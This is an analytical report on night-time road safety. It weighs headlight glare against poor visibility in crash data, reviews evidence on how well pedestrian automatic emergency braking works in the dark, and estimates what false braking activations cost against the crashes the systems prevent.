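In a 2025 paper, Brumbelow estimates that poor visibility contributes to at least 19% of single-vehicle night crashes, because cars with good headlights have 19% fewer of these crashes than cars with poor ones. He calls this estimate conservative because even the best headlights provide much less light than daylight. Police record glare in only 0.1% to 0.2% of night crashes. To do as much harm as poor visibility, glare would have to be about 100 times as common in crashes as police records indicate, and Brumbelow considers under-recording on that scale virtually impossible.

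The ratio of harm from poor light to harm from glare is smaller when both percentages describe the same crashes. The 19% applies only to cars with poor headlights, which had 56% of the crashes in the ratings study. Giving every car in that study good headlights would have prevented about one in seven of the single-vehicle night crashes. Glare is more common in single-vehicle crashes than in others. In the three states with paired drivers, 42% to 49% of the glare drivers were in single-vehicle crashes, compared with 19% to 34% of the rest. This means glare was recorded in 0.2% to 0.3% of single-vehicle night crashes, so poor light does about 50 to 75 times as much harm.

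American police probably miss much of the glare, too. Brumbelow compares his rates with two others. NHTSA investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and found headlight glare in 0.2% of them, and British police recorded "dazzling headlights" in 0.31% of nearly 850,000 collisions between 2014 and 2023. He calls these broadly consistent with the state figures, but notes that they don't account for the time of day, which matters a lot because headlights rarely dazzle anyone in daylight. If 27% of those crashes also happened at night, the rates become 0.7% and 1.1% of night crashes, five to eight times the rate in the 11 states. The comparison is rough because the British figure covers only collisions that injured someone.

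The design of the forms may explain some of the gap. In Iowa and Illinois, officers can choose only one entry from the list of vision obstructions that includes glare, so they may record another obstruction instead. If police in all 11 states miss glare as often as the comparison suggests, glare contributes to roughly 1% to 2.5% of single-vehicle night crashes. Poor light would then do about 6 to 14 times as much harm as glare.

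Even that range compares two different kinds of evidence. Officers seldom have reason to write that a driver's own headlamps were too dim, so a count of such remarks would probably make poor visibility look harmless. Brumbelow could detect its effect only by comparing the crash rates of cars with different headlamps. Nobody can do this for glare, because the car that dazzled the driver usually drives on, and investigators then cannot tell what model it was, how it performed in IIHS tests or whether its high beams were on. *Lighting the way* acknowledges that if glare mainly makes drivers hit something other than the dazzling vehicle, its effects "would not be discernable in retrospective crash data". The Ohio accounts suggest that dazzled drivers usually do hit something else.

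IIHS responds, among other things, that reports may also overstate glare, since drivers can blame it to avoid admitting fault, and experiments show that people overestimate how much it impairs their vision. This is plausible, but some cases would still be unrecorded.

Another argument, from Brumbelow, is that if police undercounted glare a hundredfold, sun glare would have to cause every daytime crash within an hour of sunrise or sunset. This assumes that police miss sun glare and headlight glare equally often, but the low sun is often still there when an officer arrives, while the oncoming car has gone.

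The flat trend in recorded glare crashes is better evidence, because a police force that misses most glare crashes every year would still record more of them if glare were causing many more. IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven't increased* (2025) adds that the share of tested headlights producing excessive glare fell from 21% on 2017 models to 3% on 2025 models, though those tests use new cars, before loads and wear affect headlight aim. The flat crash trend makes it unlikely that brighter headlights have caused a large increase in crashes. It could hide a smaller increase if the drivers most sensitive to glare have been giving up driving at night.

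### Measuring glare on British roads

The British government commissioned a study that measured glare on the road instead of relying on crash records. To measure luminance, Beard and colleagues at TRL mounted a camera where a British driver's eyes would be, in the right-hand seat of a left-hand-drive Ford Focus. They drove the car for about 50 hours at night, mostly in Berkshire and Surrey, between March and May 2025. An observer in the back pressed a button whenever the glare seemed strong enough to interfere with driving. Other instruments recorded the car's position and tilt, and a roof camera read the number plates of oncoming vehicles.

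The researchers analysed the results with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Peak luminance was the best predictor of a button press. The likelihood of glare jumped at about 40,000 candelas per square metre, and about 20% of the images contained a light source brighter than that.

The step may be due as much to the scenes as to the eye. The brightness readings cluster around two values, one near 1,000 for dark, empty roads and one near 42,000, probably for scenes with headlamps in view. Crossing 40,000 may therefore mean little more than that a headlamp has come close. The observers did not press the button for some of the highest readings, above 58,000, which came from brake lights, traffic signals and a street lamp, but they did press it at about 22,500 when an oncoming car tipped upward on a raised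 crossing.

Glare was also more likely when the car was climbing or rounding a right-hand bend, since both put the driver's eyes in the path of oncoming low beams. Beard and colleagues conclude that stricter headlamp rules would still leave many instances of glare, because such rules would not change the shape of the road.

The make and model of the oncoming vehicle influenced the predictions almost as much as peak luminance did. Of the ten models most strongly linked to glare, nine were SUVs or other larger vehicles and eight probably had LED headlamps. Vehicle type had little effect on the measured luminance, though, so larger vehicles might dazzle for some other reason, such as lamp height. The Transport Canada track test gives more support to brightness as the explanation. Beard and colleagues advise extreme caution with their vehicle results, because the roof camera read few number plates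 in the dark and its clock could be up to two seconds out.

This study does not establish how often glare impairs British drivers. Observers were pressing the button to report glare in only 0.7% of the records used to test the model, but all seven were men from the project team and none had cataracts. The model detected three-quarters of the glare records, but only about 3% of the records it flagged were real cases, so it is more useful for showing where glare arises than for predicting it. The team also could not determine how often headlamps exceed the legal intensity limit, one of its three research questions, because converting luminance to intensity requires the distance to the lamp.

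### People who stop driving at night

The team also surveyed 1,850 drivers through a panel run by the RAC, a motoring organisation. Of these, 97% said oncoming headlights dazzled them at least sometimes. Because of bright headlights, 4% had stopped driving at night and 29% drove less at night. Another 22% wished they could cut back but had no choice.

Crash records don't capture the trips people lose when they stop driving after dark. If a 78-year-old gives up night driving, the number of night crashes may fall, and a measure based on crashes would count the lost trips as a gain in safety.

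*Too bright to ignore* (College of Optometrists, 2026) reports an RAC survey of 1,745 drivers from January 2026. Among those who now drove less at night because of glare, 36% had less contact with friends, 24% saw less of their family, and 15% found it harder to get to important events such as healthcare appointments. According to OT (2025), the Association of Optometrists' magazine, Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told MPs that glare can lead to social isolation even though police statistics show no increase in collisions. In the same debate, the MP Peter Lamb said that police attend about 280 collisions a year in which headlight glare played a part, six of them fatal.

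It is less certain how many people have really changed their habits. In the 2026 survey, 25% of those who found headlights too bright had cut or given up night driving, compared with 33% of all drivers in the 2025 survey. Oddly, drivers aged 17 to 34 in the 2025 survey were the most likely both to say that headlights never dazzled them and to say that they had cut or stopped night driving because of bright headlights (61%). Some older people who blame headlights may have untreated cataracts or the wrong glasses, which an eye test could pick up. However, the 2025 survey included only people who drive at least once a month, so it missed anyone who had given up driving.

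None of these studies estimates the value of the lost trips, so a comparison of crashes alone leaves them out. NHTSA said in October 2026 that it would rewrite its lighting standards to address concerns about glare, according to Reuters' *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026). If the new rules reduce glare by cutting the light on the road, the crash evidence suggests they will cause more deaths than they prevent. But glare has also stopped some people from going out after dark, which is a good reason to look for ways to reduce it without cutting that light.

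## How well does automatic emergency braking work for pedestrians in the dark?

Automatic braking could protect pedestrians without adding glare for other drivers, but most systems rely on a camera, which needs the headlamps on an unlit road as much as the driver does.

### From sensor to brake

Most cars with automatic emergency braking have a camera behind the windscreen, a radar at the front, or both. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of radio waves, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works equally well in daylight and darkness, but a human body returns a much weaker echo than a car does, and the echo carries little information about shape. A few cars add lidar, which measures distance with pulses of infrared laser light, or a thermal camera, which detects body heat, and neither needs headlamps.

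Software trained on many labelled images then scores each part of the camera's picture for how closely it resembles a pedestrian, and treats it as one if the score passes a threshold. Darkness lowers the scores because the camera collects less light in each frame. It can compensate only by exposing the frame for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or by amplifying the signal, which adds grain. A black coat also has as little contrast with an unlit road for a camera as it has for a driver. Engineers could lower the threshold to detect more people in dark coats, but the car would then brake more often for things that are not people.

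A low beam also leaves most of the body unlit. The table gives the distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian to stop in time, again assuming that it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². The last column gives the height of the beam's cut-off at that distance, on the side facing oncoming traffic, for a lamp 0.66 m above the road that points 1% down.

| Speed | Detection distance needed | Time to collision | Height of cut-off |
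|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 15 m | 1.3 s | 51 cm |
| 37 mph | 28 m | 1.7 s | 38 cm |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 1.9 s | 27 cm |
| 60 mph | 65 m | 2.4 s | 1 cm |

When the camera must detect a pedestrian, the low beam lights the legs up to about the knee at 25 mph, only the shins at 45 mph, and almost nothing at 60 mph. The low beam reaches higher on the kerb side, and a high beam lights the whole body.

Time to collision is the time left before impact if the car and the pedestrian both keep their speed and direction. It matters because a person crossing the road is usually not yet in front of the car when the system has to respond. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.8 m in the 1.3 seconds available at 25 mph. If the car would hit that person a quarter of the way across its front, as in many track tests, the person is still about 1.4 m outside the car's path when braking must begin. At 45 mph the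 distance is 2.3 m. The software has to predict from a series of frames that the person will keep walking, and it has fewer frames to use if it first detects the person late.

Most systems warn the driver before they brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop from 45 mph only if the warning comes 59 m ahead of the pedestrian. On low beam, the camera may not be able to detect a pedestrian at that distance, so the warning may come too late for the driver to stop. Late detection also makes automatic braking less effective. At the same speed, the car can stop if the system detects the pedestrian at 39 m, but it hits them at about 28 mph if the system detects them at 28 m.

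Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs of 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. According to the summary by Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, systems braked later and slowed the vehicle less at night with low beams than by day or at night with high beams.

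### The first broad evidence from crashes

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) was the first published study of real crashes to cover many manufacturers. IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), attached it to their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require systems that work in all light conditions.

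Cicchino compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB, using model years 2017 to 2020 of cars on which the system was optional. Police in 18 states had recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars. Cars with the system had 24.0 such crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. After she allowed for the model, the driver's age and sex, the state, the year and the headlight rating, the difference shrank to 27% (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%).

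Insurance records don't show where or when people drive, so she also used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares the number of pedestrian crashes with the number of times the same kind of car was struck from behind, which pedestrian AEB should not affect. The rear-end crashes stand in for how much the cars travel in given conditions. This gave a reduction of 25% (5% to 41%), close to the first result, and let her split the effect by light, speed limit and manoeuvre:

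| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower | 49% lower to 9% lower |
| Dark with street lights, dawn or dusk | 33% lower | 56% lower to 1% higher |
| Dark, no street lights | 32% higher | 25% lower to 133% higher |
| Limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower | 55% lower to 2% higher |
| Limit of 30–35 mph | 34% lower | 54% lower to 5% lower |
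| Limit of 40–45 mph | 22% lower | 45% lower to 19% higher |
| Limit of 50 mph or more | 32% higher | 30% lower to 150% higher |
| Not turning | 34% lower | 49% lower to 13% lower |
| Turning | 10% higher | 29% lower to 68% higher |

Only about 70 of the 646 crashes in this analysis happened on unlit roads, so the confidence interval for those roads is very wide. People often quote the result as "no effect", but it is consistent with a modest benefit, though not one as large as in daylight. The difference between unlit roads and daylight is statistically significant. The evidence on speed is weaker, because only about 50 crashes happened on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, and the differences between those roads and slower ones were not statistically significant.

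More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with AEB also had high-beam assist, and most of those without AEB lacked it. Some of the benefit on lit roads could therefore come from better headlamp use. This overlap makes the result on unlit roads look worse for AEB, because cars with two technologies that should help at night still did no better than cars without AEB.

Hondas and Subarus accounted for 69% of the pedestrian crashes in the study, so the 27% figure largely reflects those two manufacturers' systems from 2017 to 2020.

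In 2019, 48% of American pedestrian deaths happened on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or both. Cicchino's study had too few deaths to analyze them separately. For crashes that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian, the insured-years method gave a reduction of 21% (43% fewer to 9% more) and the comparison with rear-end crashes gave 3% (40% fewer to 56% more). When Cicchino left out crashes on unlit roads, crashes on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, and crashes involving turning cars, the reductions were 52% and 44%, although only the first was significant. We would expect this pattern if the systems worked well within a limited range of conditions and hardly at all outside it.

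Pedestrians struck by cars with AEB were as likely to be seriously hurt or killed as those struck by cars without it, even though braking too late to avoid a crash should still make it less severe. Cicchino cites estimates that a pedestrian's average risk of a severe injury is 50% at an impact speed of 33 mph and 75% at 41 mph, so slowing from 45 to 28 mph would greatly reduce the risk. She suggests that AEB prevents the slower, better-lit crashes, so the remaining ones are more severe on average.

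### What has changed on newer cars

The largest study since then is the *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with NHTSA. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with non-motorists, compared with a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes for ordinary AEB.

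The 9% is a third of the IIHS figure. Part of the gap may arise because PARTS counts crashes with non-motorists, including cyclists, whom a system built to recognise pedestrians may miss. PARTS also covers a wider range of models, including some older ones. It records whether a car left the factory with the system, not whether the driver had it switched on, so a system that is always on would probably do somewhat better.

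PARTS found that the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, a later PARTS study, put the reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries at up to 60%, with the newest cars doing best. Its key findings on pedestrians include no such improvement. The back of a car is a much easier target than a pedestrian in the dark because it is large, has lamps and reflectors, and usually moves in the same direction as the car behind.

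Swedish data give a more encouraging but uncertain result for darkness. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) covers 2,160 collisions between pedestrians and cars of model years 2012 to 2022, again using rear-end crashes for comparison. Pedestrian AEB reduced collisions by 20% overall (plus or minus 10 percentage points), 20% in daylight (plus or minus 12) and 17% in darkness (plus or minus 18). An earlier Swedish study had found no benefit in darkness.

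The figure for darkness narrowly misses statistical significance, and it combines lit and unlit roads. If AEB cut crashes by a third on lit roads and did nothing on unlit ones, the mix of night crashes in the IIHS sample would give an average reduction of about 23%, well within the Swedish range. The result is therefore compatible with AEB still failing on unlit roads. The calculation is also a ratio of four counts, with no adjustment for the driver or the car's headlamps, so some of the benefit may come from other features of newer cars, on which AEB is more common.

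Amin and colleagues also found no difference in how badly the pedestrians were hurt. They suggest this may be because the system either prevents the crash entirely or doesn't brake at all. If so, missed detections account for much of the remaining harm, and braking harder or earlier in cases where the system already responds would do little to reduce it.

Crash records take years to reflect a change in design. IIHS introduced its night test in August 2022, and the newest cars are from model year 2023 in the American data and 2022 in the Swedish data. These studies therefore include few cars with systems designed with a night test in mind.

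### Track tests at night

To prepare its night test, IIHS ran eight small SUVs down a covered track in full darkness, once on high beam and once on low. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that most did worse than by day, especially on low beam. The exception was the Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar and did about the same in the dark as by day, when it was the worst of the eight.

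The two best performers at night, the Toyota C-HR and the Ford Bronco Sport, combined radar with a camera, but three other SUVs with both sensors did no better than the two that had only cameras. Good headlights did not guarantee good performance either. On low beam, the C-HR beat every other model even when fitted with headlights that IIHS rates poor, while the two worst performers, the Honda CR-V and the Volvo XC40, had headlights rated good. One reason may be that IIHS rates headlights by the light they deliver 25 cm above the ground, which is a poor measure of how much of a pedestrian's upper body the camera can detect.

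For the first official ratings, IIHS tested cars in less than 1 lux of surrounding light, about as much as a full moon gives. In one test, a dummy crossed the road as the car approached at 12 and 25 mph. In the other, the dummy faced away from the car at the edge of the lane, and the car approached at 25 and 37 mph. Each car made five runs in each condition on dry pavement. IIHS weighted the high-beam and low-beam results by which setting a driver was more likely to be using, and gave credit for high-beam assist.

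According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), four of the first 23 vehicles tested at night earned the top rating, superior. Seven were rated advanced, eight basic, and four earned no credit. In the daytime test, 19 of the same 23 had been rated superior or advanced. At night, only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the pedestrian dummy in every scenario, at every speed, and with both low and high beams. None of the advanced-rated vehicles could avoid it at 37 mph, and most had trouble at lower speeds with low beams.

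Since 2024 IIHS has combined its day and night tests into one rating that gives the night tests more weight, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve. A later test suggests that some have. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars, and none avoided a pedestrian dummy at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a repeat with newer versions of those cars: a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph, and at night they avoided it in 60% of runs.

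The improvement was uneven. *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (Streetsblog USA, 2025) reports that the Camry did best and the Malibu worst. Three years earlier, IIHS had rated the Camry superior and given the Malibu no credit, so the differences between models seem to be real and lasting. The test conditions were also favorable. The speed was low, at 25 mph, and AAA had dealers align the wheels and calibrate the sensors before testing, except on the Tesla, whose maker said the sensors needed no calibration.

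NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) says preliminary tests of 2025 models show that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency used the finding to justify its proposal to delay the braking rule, and the press release gives no pass rates, so it is hard to judge how far short the cars fell. A test of whether a car makes contact also fails a car that slows from 45 to 5 mph, just as it fails one that never brakes. Still, the finding fits AAA's results and comes from newer cars than those in any of the crash studies.

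### Reflective clothing as a cause of missed detections

Kidd and Spivey of IIHS tested whether bright or reflective clothing helps automatic emergency braking detect pedestrians, using a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. An adult dummy crossed the road from either side as each car approached at 25 mph. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, or white. The researchers lit the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

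IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. On low beam, the results for the Honda and the Mazda were:

| Car and crosswalk light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
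| CX-5, 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V struck the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of its 59. The Forester struck it in one of 53 runs. In that run the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of light, and the car slowed by 82%. These collision rates apply to this particular mix of conditions and don't give the odds of a crash on the road.

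Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips, although both responded to plain black clothing at 20 lux. The strips help human drivers recognise a person because they trace the movement of the limbs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments rather than a whole person. The CR-V also did not respond to the reflective jacket at any light level, so the problem is not confined to strips.

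More light helped only in some tests. Going from no crosswalk lighting to 20 lux raised the CX-5's speed reduction for a dummy in black from 30% to 84%, but made no difference for one in white. The CR-V slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. This may be chance, because each combination of car, clothing and lighting had at most three runs from each side of the road. High beams helped both cars with black clothing on the unlit track, raising the reduction from 0% to 40% for the CR-V and from 30% to 68% for the CX-5.

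Road workers' clothing usually has reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, which Kidd and Spivey thought might preserve the human outline. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) partly tested this idea with a fluorescent shirt and trousers of the highest American visibility class. By day, the four cars avoided the dummy in this outfit 95% of the time. At night, the outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The Accord was among the cars that did worse. Honda's CR-V had also failed with reflective clothing in the IIHS test, but two models are too few to show whether Honda's systems share a flaw.

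The Forester's near-perfect results show that the problem is not inherent in the technology. The other two cars' results suggest that manufacturers tune their software too closely to the standard dummy, which in IIHS tests wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers have got better at meeting test standards, but their systems do less well in situations the tests don't cover.

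### Fitting a system, passing a test and preventing crashes

Nearly every new American car now has some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met their pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Both tests use another vehicle, not a pedestrian. Most current systems can do much more than this, but a buyer can't tell from "has AEB" on a specification sheet how well a car will brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat crossing an unlit road.

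Test results are more informative, provided the buyer knows what the test measured. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program began evaluating pedestrian AEB with model year 2027, a year later than planned. In September 2026 the agency also announced that 102 models had met its new pedestrian protection criteria. Those criteria concern injuries from the bonnet and bumper when a car hits someone (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*), so a car can meet them without braking for a pedestrian.

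A good result in the IIHS night test covers a narrow set of conditions. The fastest run is at 37 mph, but over 60% of American pedestrian deaths in 2019 happened on roads with limits of 40 mph or more. IIHS does not test a turning car at night, although the car was turning in 30% of the crashes that Cicchino analysed by condition. The test also uses a dummy in standard clothes on dry pavement.

Rankings on the track may also differ from rankings on the road. Before any adjustment, Hondas with pedestrian AEB had 42% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year than Hondas without it, while Subarus with it had 29% fewer than Subarus without it. But on the dark track in 2025, the Subaru did far better than the Honda. These results don't contradict each other, because they involve different generations of equipment and most of the road crashes happened in daylight.

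Only crash records can establish whether the systems rated superior at night save pedestrians on unlit roads. The first study, by Cicchino, included about 70 crashes on unlit roads, too few to confirm a 30% reduction. A study with similar cars and methods would need roughly 350 to 400 such crashes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

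## What do unneeded braking and driver over-reliance cost?

A system that brakes on weaker evidence misses fewer pedestrians on unlit roads, but it also brakes more often for shadows, signs and steel plates, which could surprise the driver behind. Drivers who trust the system may also watch the road less. Both effects offset some of the benefit of automatic braking.

### Why fewer missed detections mean more false activations

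The software brakes when an object's score passes a threshold, and some harmless objects score higher than some pedestrians. As an invented example, suppose that harmless objects score 0 on average and pedestrians in the dark score 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A better sensor raises the pedestrians' average to 4, so the two sets of scores overlap less. The same pattern holds for any detector whose scores overlap.

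| Threshold for braking | Pedestrians missed, ordinary sensor | Pedestrians missed, better sensor | Harmless objects mistaken for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% | 0.003% |

With the ordinary sensor, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 cuts missed pedestrians from 50% to 16%, but the system mistakes 17 times as many harmless objects for people. The better sensor misses 16% with the threshold still at 3, with no extra false activations. With its threshold at about 3.5, it makes fewer of both errors than the ordinary sensor does at 3, missing 31% of pedestrians and mistaking 0.02% of harmless objects for people.

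Adding a second sensor doesn't remove the trade-off between missed hazards and unneeded braking. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of hazards and mistake 1% of harmless objects for hazards, independently of one another. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses 1% of hazards and brakes for about 2% of harmless objects. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes for one harmless object in 10,000 but misses 19% of hazards.

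*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes how Ford limited automatic braking in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The system combines radar and camera data and brakes only when confidence is high. It needs less evidence to sound a warning, and radar alone can trigger one for a moving object. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance behind the car in front, does not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target, such as a sign or an overpass, and that sudden, unneeded braking would endanger the traffic around the car.

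### How many false activations is one prevented crash worth?

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very selective system will usually brake unnecessarily more often than it brakes for a pedestrian. Suppose the average car needs emergency braking for a pedestrian once in 4,000 years and brakes unnecessarily once in 40. In a year, 4,000 cars would then have one real need and 100 false activations. At these rates, the system is still worth having if the average false activation does less than a hundredth of the harm that a real one prevents.

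The assumed rate of real need is about right. In Cicchino's IIHS study, cars without pedestrian AEB had 41.6 police-reported pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, or one per 2,400 car-years. A 27% reduction would prevent one crash per 8,900 car-years. At one false activation per 40 car-years, there would be about 220 false activations for each crash prevented. For the system to reduce harm overall, the average false activation must do less than 1/220 of the harm of the average prevented crash.

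Only the false activations that the pedestrian function adds should count against it, because AEB also brakes for other vehicles. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, about 27 times the number of pedestrians killed or injured. Most situations that call for emergency braking therefore don't involve pedestrians.

The rate of false activations is much harder to measure, because drivers rarely report them and the car may keep no record.

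### What defect investigations found

The best American evidence comes from complaints about particular models. In an early case, more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers reported braking with nothing ahead (Claims Journal, 2019). In April 2024, NHTSA widened an investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord to cover 2.99 million cars, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) concerns the Volkswagen Atlas, and *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017* (2024) gives the totals for that model. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler heavy trucks.

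Hyundai recalled some of its newest Tucson SUVs and Santa Cruz pickups in May 2026 because camera software could apply the brakes too early. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the number of incidents, and *Forward collision avoidance system may activate brakes unexpectedly* (2026) gives the number of vehicles. NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in Teslas with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

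| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reports of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | about 550,000 | over 840 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (complaints to NHTSA only) | 2.99 million | 1,294 | 0.4 | 31 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 423,062 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |
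| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (cruise control) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |

Tesla's figure is the closest to a field rate, although the fault was in cruise control, not AEB. About 3.7% of the cars had at least one report over roughly four and a half years, or one per 120 car-years. The real rate of events must be higher, because each car is counted only once. Almost all of the reports came from Tesla's own files. Only 1,182 drivers had complained to NHTSA, or 1.7 per 1,000 cars, which is in line with the other models. If other manufacturers' drivers also rarely complain to the agency, the low rates in the table are weak evidence that unneeded braking is rare.

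The Tesla case is also relevant to the choice of sensors, because part of the complaint data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, so unneeded braking isn't mainly a problem of darkness. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Publicity had increased complaints earlier, so the drop probably overstates the improvement.

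Nobody reported a collision in any of the 25,900 Teslas. If one in 8,600 such incidents had ended in a crash, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one crash among them. The typical car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, which was fairly safe because a following driver who copies the braking loses only part of the gap. If that driver reacts after a delay t, the gap shrinks by Δv × t, where Δv is the speed lost. With a loss of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, it shrinks by 10 m, while a car following two seconds behind at 70 mph has 63 m. If the car in front brakes from 70 mph to a standstill, the same delay shrinks the gap by 47 m, and anyone following less than 1.5 seconds behind will hit it.

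AEB brakes harder than cruise control, and some of its false activations ended in crashes. In all four Hyundai crashes, another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. For most of the cars, about 1% to 2% of the reports mention a crash. In another Honda case at NHTSA, covering the Insight and Passport, there were three crashes among 475 reports. For the Daimler trucks, 7% of the reports mention a crash, and one report involves a death. Daimler told NHTSA that most activations are very brief and slow the truck by only about 5 mph.

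Another braking system, OnGuard, had a much lower claim rate on the same truck models. It may have a better sensor, or it may have a higher threshold for braking that also makes it miss more real hazards. Complaints about unneeded braking can't show which, because drivers don't complain to a defect office when a truck fails to brake and they avoid the crash themselves.

### Setting these crashes against the ones AEB prevents

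For Honda, crashes linked to unneeded braking can be compared with those prevented by AEB without knowing the rate of false activations. After adding the manufacturer's reports, NHTSA linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to possible unneeded braking in the CR-V and Accord. If the 2.99 million cars had been on the road for about four years on average, those crashes occurred over about 12 million car-years. In that time, AEB would have prevented about 1,350 pedestrian crashes at the rate in Cicchino's study, or about 450 with the smaller 9% reduction that PARTS found. Even on the lower estimate, unneeded braking would have caused as many crashes as AEB prevented only if owners and Honda had failed to report roughly nine in ten of them.

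The reports may well have left out many incidents, since a driver hit from behind may blame the other driver. But the investigation does not establish that every reported activation was false. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners replied that dealers either couldn't reproduce the fault or told them it was normal.

Cicchino's study allows a rough check that doesn't depend on complaints. Her second method used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as its baseline. If unneeded braking had made those crashes 10% more common, this method would have overstated the benefit, at about 34% compared with 27% from the insured-years method. Its actual estimate was 25%. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a 10% rise, but there is no sign of a large one.

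The two kinds of crash also differ greatly in severity. Cicchino cites a 50% risk of severe injury for a pedestrian struck at 33 mph. The NTSB cites Doecke and colleagues, who put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a 39 mph rear-end impact at under 1%. If one false activation in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, and each of these crashes does 1/50 of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, the average false activation does 1/5,000 of that harm, far below the break-even of 1/220. Many of the pedestrian crashes that AEB prevents happen below 33 mph, which narrows the margin, but drivers are more likely to report a false activation that ends in a crash, which widens it. A motorcyclist following closely is at greater risk of injury than a car driver because a motorcycle has no body to protect the rider.

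On this evidence, false activations of today's AEB do much less physical harm than the system prevents. This may not hold if a carmaker tunes the system to brake more readily for dark shapes at night.

### Two tests for false activations

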